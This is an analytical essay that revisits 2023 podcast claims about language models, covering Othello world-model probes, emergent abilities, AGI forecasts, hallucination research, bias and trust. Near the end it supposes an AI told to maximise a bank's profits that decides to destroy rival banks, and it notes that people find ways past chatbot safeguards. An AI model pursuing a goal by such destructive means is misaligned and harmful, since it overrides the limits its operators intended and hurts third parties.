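At each layer, the model turns the game so far into a list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained the probe to predict from those numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, against about 26 per cent when the numbers came from an untrained model.

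A model might contain such information without using it, so Li and colleagues altered the numbers until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and then let the model finish its prediction. The predicted moves fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. The method worked even on positions that no legal game could reach.

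Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a much simpler probe was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. They also found that late in a game the model often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the layer where the full board became readable, so it seems to have shortcuts that do not need the whole board.

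Later studies have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models developed very similar internal maps of the board. With the full set of random games, each model made an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3 to 6 per cent, and on games by real players it was above 20 per cent.

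In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can use its board for other tasks. They gave Othello models small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position. A model that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained model was also worse at telling different positions apart. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, as if it had recovered just "enough of" the board for its original task.

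The same team trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

Musser was right that the Othello model contains a representation of the board, and Li and colleagues showed that this representation affects the model's moves. His claim that the model was "actually understanding the game" is more doubtful. The model learned the legal moves by training on games that nobody was trying to win, and Vafa and colleagues give good reason to think that such knowledge may not carry over to new tasks. A small model of one game also doesn't show what GPT-4 contains. Researchers still use the Othello model to work out what understanding would mean in a machine, as in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning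 Systems* (2026).

### Are the jumps real?

The other sense of emergence, in which abilities appear suddenly as models grow, had met a serious objection by the time Musser spoke. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses addition as an example. If only a perfect answer counts, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as one that is wildly wrong, so the scores don't show the gradual progress of small models.

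If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right (p) | Average digits right, out of 5 | Chance of a perfect answer (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 5 | 100% |

The middle column rises in equal steps. The last stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply, so a researcher who plotted only that column would see an ability appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how accuracy on four-digit addition jumped, while a measure of how far each answer was from the correct one improved much more smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps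 in image models by scoring them more strictly.

One reply is that a continuous measure can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which measures the gap between a model's probabilities and the right answers, with lower scores being better. On multiple-choice questions with four equally likely options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model does better than chance. The paper argues that even under continuous measures, some abilities appear only once a model's loss (its average prediction error in training) falls below a threshold.

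*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps vanish, and lists tasks where it still finds them, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another explanation, that models combine memory and knowledge of language with an ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

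According to OpenAI's report, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems. But it said that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task where larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

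The objection seems right about many of the published jumps, but Bushwick's statement that large models can do things small ones cannot is still true. A person who wants a sum done needs all five digits to be correct, so the last column of the table is often the one that matters in practice. Bushwick could not have known in April that the way answers are scored may partly explain why these abilities appear.

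### Artificial general intelligence

In April, Harper asked whether such models could become an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, able to reason and think as well as a person. Bushwick thought not, saying "there's no mind behind it, just the illusion of one." She said one researcher had claimed to see "glimmers" of AGI in GPT-4 in a paper that had drawn a lot of criticism.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and 12 colleagues at Microsoft, argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Bushwick did not discuss the criticism of the paper, but two weaknesses are clear. The team worked for a company that had invested heavily in OpenAI, and it tested an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use to repeat the work. The secrecy of the training data is also a problem, because a striking answer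 is weak evidence of general intelligence if nobody can check whether the model had seen something like it.

Musser was more optimistic in July. He said some kind of AGI was "definitely in the foreseeable future", and quoted a researcher who expected one within five years, perhaps at the level of a dog or a rat. He did not think language models would reach AGI alone. He thought they had more or less solved language but lacked ongoing learning and a stable sense of self, and that developers would have to add parts for symbolic reasoning and intuitive physics. He saw ChatGPT's plug-ins as a first step.

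Bushwick and Musser disagree less than they seem to, because both thought a language model on its own was not enough. But Bushwick's reason does not support her forecast. She described AGI to Musser as AI with the flexibility and capability of a human, which concerns what a system can do. Whether it has a mind, in the sense of experiences or a self, is a separate question, and a program without one might still do everything a person can. Exam results and drawings of unicorns are evidence only about capability. Musser also mixed capability with mind when he listed a sense of self among the missing parts.

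Models are now far more capable than the GPT-4 that did no better than chance on a school maths contest. This progress counts against any forecast that this line of models would stall well short of human reasoning. It supports Musser's forecast, although the five years he quoted don't end until mid-2028.

He had expected developers to improve reasoning by adding a separate part to the language models, but much of the improvement came from further training of the models themselves. Bushwick may still be right that there is no mind behind the text, since no test score can settle that.

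## Hallucination, bias and misplaced trust

In their December 2022 Scientific American article, Bushwick and Mukerjee warned that ChatGPT could produce "falsehoods and illogical statements that merely look reasonable". They did not yet have a name for the problem. In the magazine's March 2023 article, Bushwick called it hallucination, which she defined as "confidently making up falsehoods not found in its training data".

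These definitions cover different errors, and researchers use both. If a model repeats a conspiracy theory from the web, the result is false and may look reasonable, but because it was in the training data, only the 2022 wording covers it. The broader definition suits a reader better, since a false answer does the same damage wherever it came from. People were surprised in 2023 that a chatbot could produce a detailed false statement that nobody had ever written, and the narrower definition singles out that kind of error.

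In Scientific American's April episode, Bushwick told Harper that the model hallucinates because it "doesn't actually know what it's saying" and is just good at producing words that sound as if they might be true. In May, she said on Scientific American's podcast that hallucination seemed to be getting less common in more advanced models but would always be possible, "which means you can never really trust an LLM's answers".

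### Why training produces falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave the fullest theoretical account of hallucination two years later, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The same models hardly ever misspell a word. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples, while nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to read a pet's birthday from its picture.

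To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and use the language model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. For a model whose probabilities are about right overall, as they tend to be after the first stage of training, they prove that roughly

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

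with small corrections. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only sort claims about it by chance and will be wrong half the time. Twice a half is one, so nearly every date it produces for that person will be false. That is what one would expect when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

They also estimate how often this will happen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing: when many items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often on the web.

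All this holds even if every sentence in the training data is true, though errors in the data make the problem worse.

Bushwick's explanation is therefore broadly right, since training does reward plausible text. But "doesn't actually know" is too sweeping for a program that is reliable about some facts and unreliable about others. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that made the model decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that switched off this refusal. The model could invent an answer when a name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model had no facts to go with it. Bushwick's imagined example, in which ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as three million, was also atypical, because the web has plenty of text about Mars being uninhabited. An obscure person's date of birth would have been a better example.

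### Why models guess

Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know" to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while leaving the answer blank earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

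OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table adds a three-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

By the usual measure the older model, o4-mini, is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

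The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.75. At 60 per cent confidence it would lose 0.6 of a point on average, and at 90 per cent it would gain 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2 in one place, but its own formula gives 3.)

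*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports a test of this on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The team gave each model SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and stated the scoring rule each time. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With the equivalent of a three-point penalty, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

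The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The argument about incentives is convincing but incomplete, and it suits OpenAI to put much of the blame on tests. Developers decide which scores to train for and which to advertise, and OpenAI could have penalised wrong answers in its own training.

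### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Leffer took up Bushwick's forecast in a 2024 article for the magazine, *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. Kalai and colleagues cite that article as an example of the view they reject. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had just the first stage of training. They describe a program that would never hallucinate because it would use a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

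This refutes the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every possible system, but hardly anyone would use such a program as a chatbot. Bushwick was talking about products that people ask about anything, and OpenAI still called hallucination "a fundamental challenge" for those in 2025. A model can abstain when it is unsure, but to eliminate false answers it would also have to be right whenever it was sure, and nobody has built a general chatbot that does this.

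Recent figures show large differences between models, but they are easy to misread. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. As arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains, the test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance, out of only those it failed to get right. In June 2026 the rate was 28 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

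GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of the remaining 43 per cent, or about 37 in every hundred questions, which is roughly 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. Live in the Future put the figure at 1.51 because it divided 86 by 57 as if both were shares of all the questions.

In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model had the lowest rate on a revised version of the test among models that got at least 45 per cent of the questions right. If the revised test defines the rate in the same way, the model gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3 of every hundred questions (0.042 × 55). Some of the improvement since June may come from the change of test. Even so, Bushwick's forecast looks right on both counts, since the best models now give far fewer invented answers but still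 give some.

Accuracy is still the figure that gets attention. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists factual knowledge among GPT-6.2 Astra's strengths, citing an accuracy score second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. GPT-5.5 shows how little such a score reveals about what a model does when it lacks the answer.

Her conclusion that one can never really trust an answer is harder to accept as it stands. People reasonably trust encyclopedias and doctors to a degree, even though both make mistakes. How much trust a source deserves depends on how often it is wrong and whether the user can tell when it is.

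*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, measures something close to this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers put each one to 18 models several times. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. They also solved every group at least once in four tries, so they had the ability. But their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

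Small error rates add up. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance on each of four questions would get all four right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because it was built only from starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were mistakes about images, not invented facts. Still, the exam supports a modest version of Bushwick's warning, namely that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

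### The professor, the mayor and the egg

In April, Bushwick gave two examples of harm. In one, GPT had produced a false claim that "a law professor in California" had sexually harassed a student, citing a news article that did not exist. Her account was right except for the location. The accused professor, Jonathan Turley, teaches in Washington, DC. According to Aventine's *How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation*, a podcast hosted by Gary Marcus, the professor in California was Eugene Volokh of UCLA, who had asked ChatGPT about harassment accusations against professors and then telephoned Turley. ChatGPT's answer included a class trip to Alaska and a citation to a 2018 Washington Post article, but the newspaper found that there had been no such trip or article.

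Turley had written about sexual harassment, so his name and the phrase occurred together online, which probably explains why the model connected them. Reporters at the Post then asked several chatbots Volokh's question. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 declined to answer. Bing, which had access to the web, repeated the accusation and cited as evidence a real article in which Turley had denied it.

The other example was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who planned to sue because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. Aventine reports that Hood had actually helped expose the bribery scandal. He dropped the case in early 2024, by which time ChatGPT no longer repeated the claim. Late that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to print certain names, including Hood's and Turley's. OpenAI had apparently blocked the names, which prevents the libel but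 also prevents true answers about either man.

Leffer described a lighter case, the melted egg, in Scientific American's early autumn episode. A screenshot showed the claim that "an egg can be melted", with instructions, as Google's top result. By her account, ChatGPT had generated the text for the question-and-answer site Quora, and Google's ranking software had promoted it. Google had copied the chatbot's mistake and removed the label that might have warned the reader. Bushwick had imagined this in May, describing a future web where AI programs draw their answers from text by other AI programs.

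Court cases have since provided much more evidence of harm. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court fined lawyers more than $110,000 over 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations. Many more lawyers were using the models and more people were checking, so the rise does not mean that the models had got worse. Still, these lawyers had a professional duty to verify what they filed.

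### Bias in, bias out

When Harper asked about bias in April, Bushwick sang an adapted Taylor Swift lyric: "It's us. Hi! We're the problem." People write the training data, and the model learns their prejudices along with their grammar.

In the October episode of Scientific American's podcast, Leffer said data journalist Meredith Broussard had told her that Common Crawl contains many white supremacist sites and a lot of hate speech. Broussard summed up the problem as "bias in, bias out". Leffer added that web text overrepresents people who can get online and feel free to post. Bushwick took this to mean wealthier people and Western countries, and suggested that the very old and very young might be missing too. Developers can filter out hate speech, as Leffer and Bushwick acknowledged, but filtering cannot add text that people never wrote.

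Leffer also said that models seem to magnify stereotypes, which Broussard's phrase does not explain. One reason may be how a model chooses words. Suppose the training text leads it to give "she" a probability of 60 per cent and "he" 40 per cent when a sentence mentions a nurse. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely words, to 0.5 raises "she" to 69 per cent. If the software always picks the most likely word, it calls every nurse "she". Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the stereotype, depending on whose preferences the developer collects.

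*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan in Nature in October 2025, measured bias in 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models trained on web text. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although census data show no systematic age gap in the American workforce. When the researchers had ChatGPT write and assess CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced, and it rated older men most highly. The models in the study are older than those now on sale, but fine-tuning had not removed the bias from ChatGPT nearly three years after its release.

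### Why people believe chatbots

Jonathan May warned in March that a statement is not true just because a model produces it. Bushwick worried that people would forget this as the text became more humanlike. In April she argued that we tend to project thoughts and feelings onto objects, and so assume that whatever converses with us is a person. Once we assume that a machine thinks as we do, we trust it more, and it can influence what we do. In May she mentioned another reason people trust the answers, which is their authoritative tone.

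She compared this to satellite navigation. Drivers who knew the way took wrong turns because they followed the device's directions, and Harper recalled that some drove into lakes. The comparison illustrates misplaced trust but doesn't support her explanation for it, since people trusted these devices mainly because they were usually right, and hardly because they seemed human. If the same is true of chatbots, trust will grow as errors become rarer, and users will be less prepared for the errors that remain.

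She also cited a recent study of moral judgment, without naming it. Her description matches *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published that month. They had asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments on both sides. Each of 767 Americans then read one of the arguments and judged either whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person or whether to push a stranger in front of it. Their judgments shifted towards the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said the argument had not influenced them.

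Bushwick reported the finding accurately, but the study does not test her explanation, because nobody in it read the same advice in a less humanlike style. An argument printed in a leaflet might also sway people.

She also wondered about someone choosing how to vote based on a chatbot's false information. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive with further training for persuasion, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive with instructions on how to argue. They persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings support Bushwick's worry about false information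 more than her emphasis on humanlike text. However, the study measured opinions after a chat, which may not last until polling day.

### Guardrails and the larger risks

Guardrails are limits that developers place on what a model will produce. Bushwick wrote in March that without them a chatbot might give a terrorist instructions for a weapon, write threatening messages for a harassment campaign or supply a foreign agent with election misinformation. In April she reported the view that companies should have guardrails in place before releasing a chatbot.

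In the May episode, Bose called the safeguards "rules the models have to follow", which makes them sound firmer than they are. A block on a name works like a rule, but most refusals come from fine-tuning, which only makes an unwanted answer less likely. Bushwick replied that people were constantly finding ways round the limits and would never stop trying. She expected the problem to grow as companies built AI into every browser and word processor. Marcus had likened the models to "bulls in a china shop". Their pessimism still seems justified, since, according to arrowtsx.dev, the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in 2026 because someone had found a way past its safeguards.

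At the end of the May episode, Bushwick said she worried less about what AI would do to people on its own than about "what some people will do to other people using AI as a tool". Propaganda, fraud, the loss of stable careers and the decline of the web all seemed more immediate to her than a machine that destroys humanity. She did not claim that such a catastrophe would be less serious or could not happen.

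She gave two reasons for not dismissing it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop the technique used to train these models, took it seriously, and a program could do great harm without being sentient. She said that an AI told to maximise a bank's profits, and given enough initiative, might conclude that the best method was to destroy all the other banks.

Hinton's expertise is a reason to listen, though other experts disagreed with him. The bank example is a better argument because it doesn't assume that the machine has a mind, which fits Bushwick's view that there is none behind the text. It also makes her ranking of the dangers less clear, since a person sets the goal and a machine finds the harmful way to reach it, so the danger belongs partly to both categories. Bushwick thought that limits on how people use the technology, human oversight, and enough caution to look for problems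 before release would help with either kind of danger.
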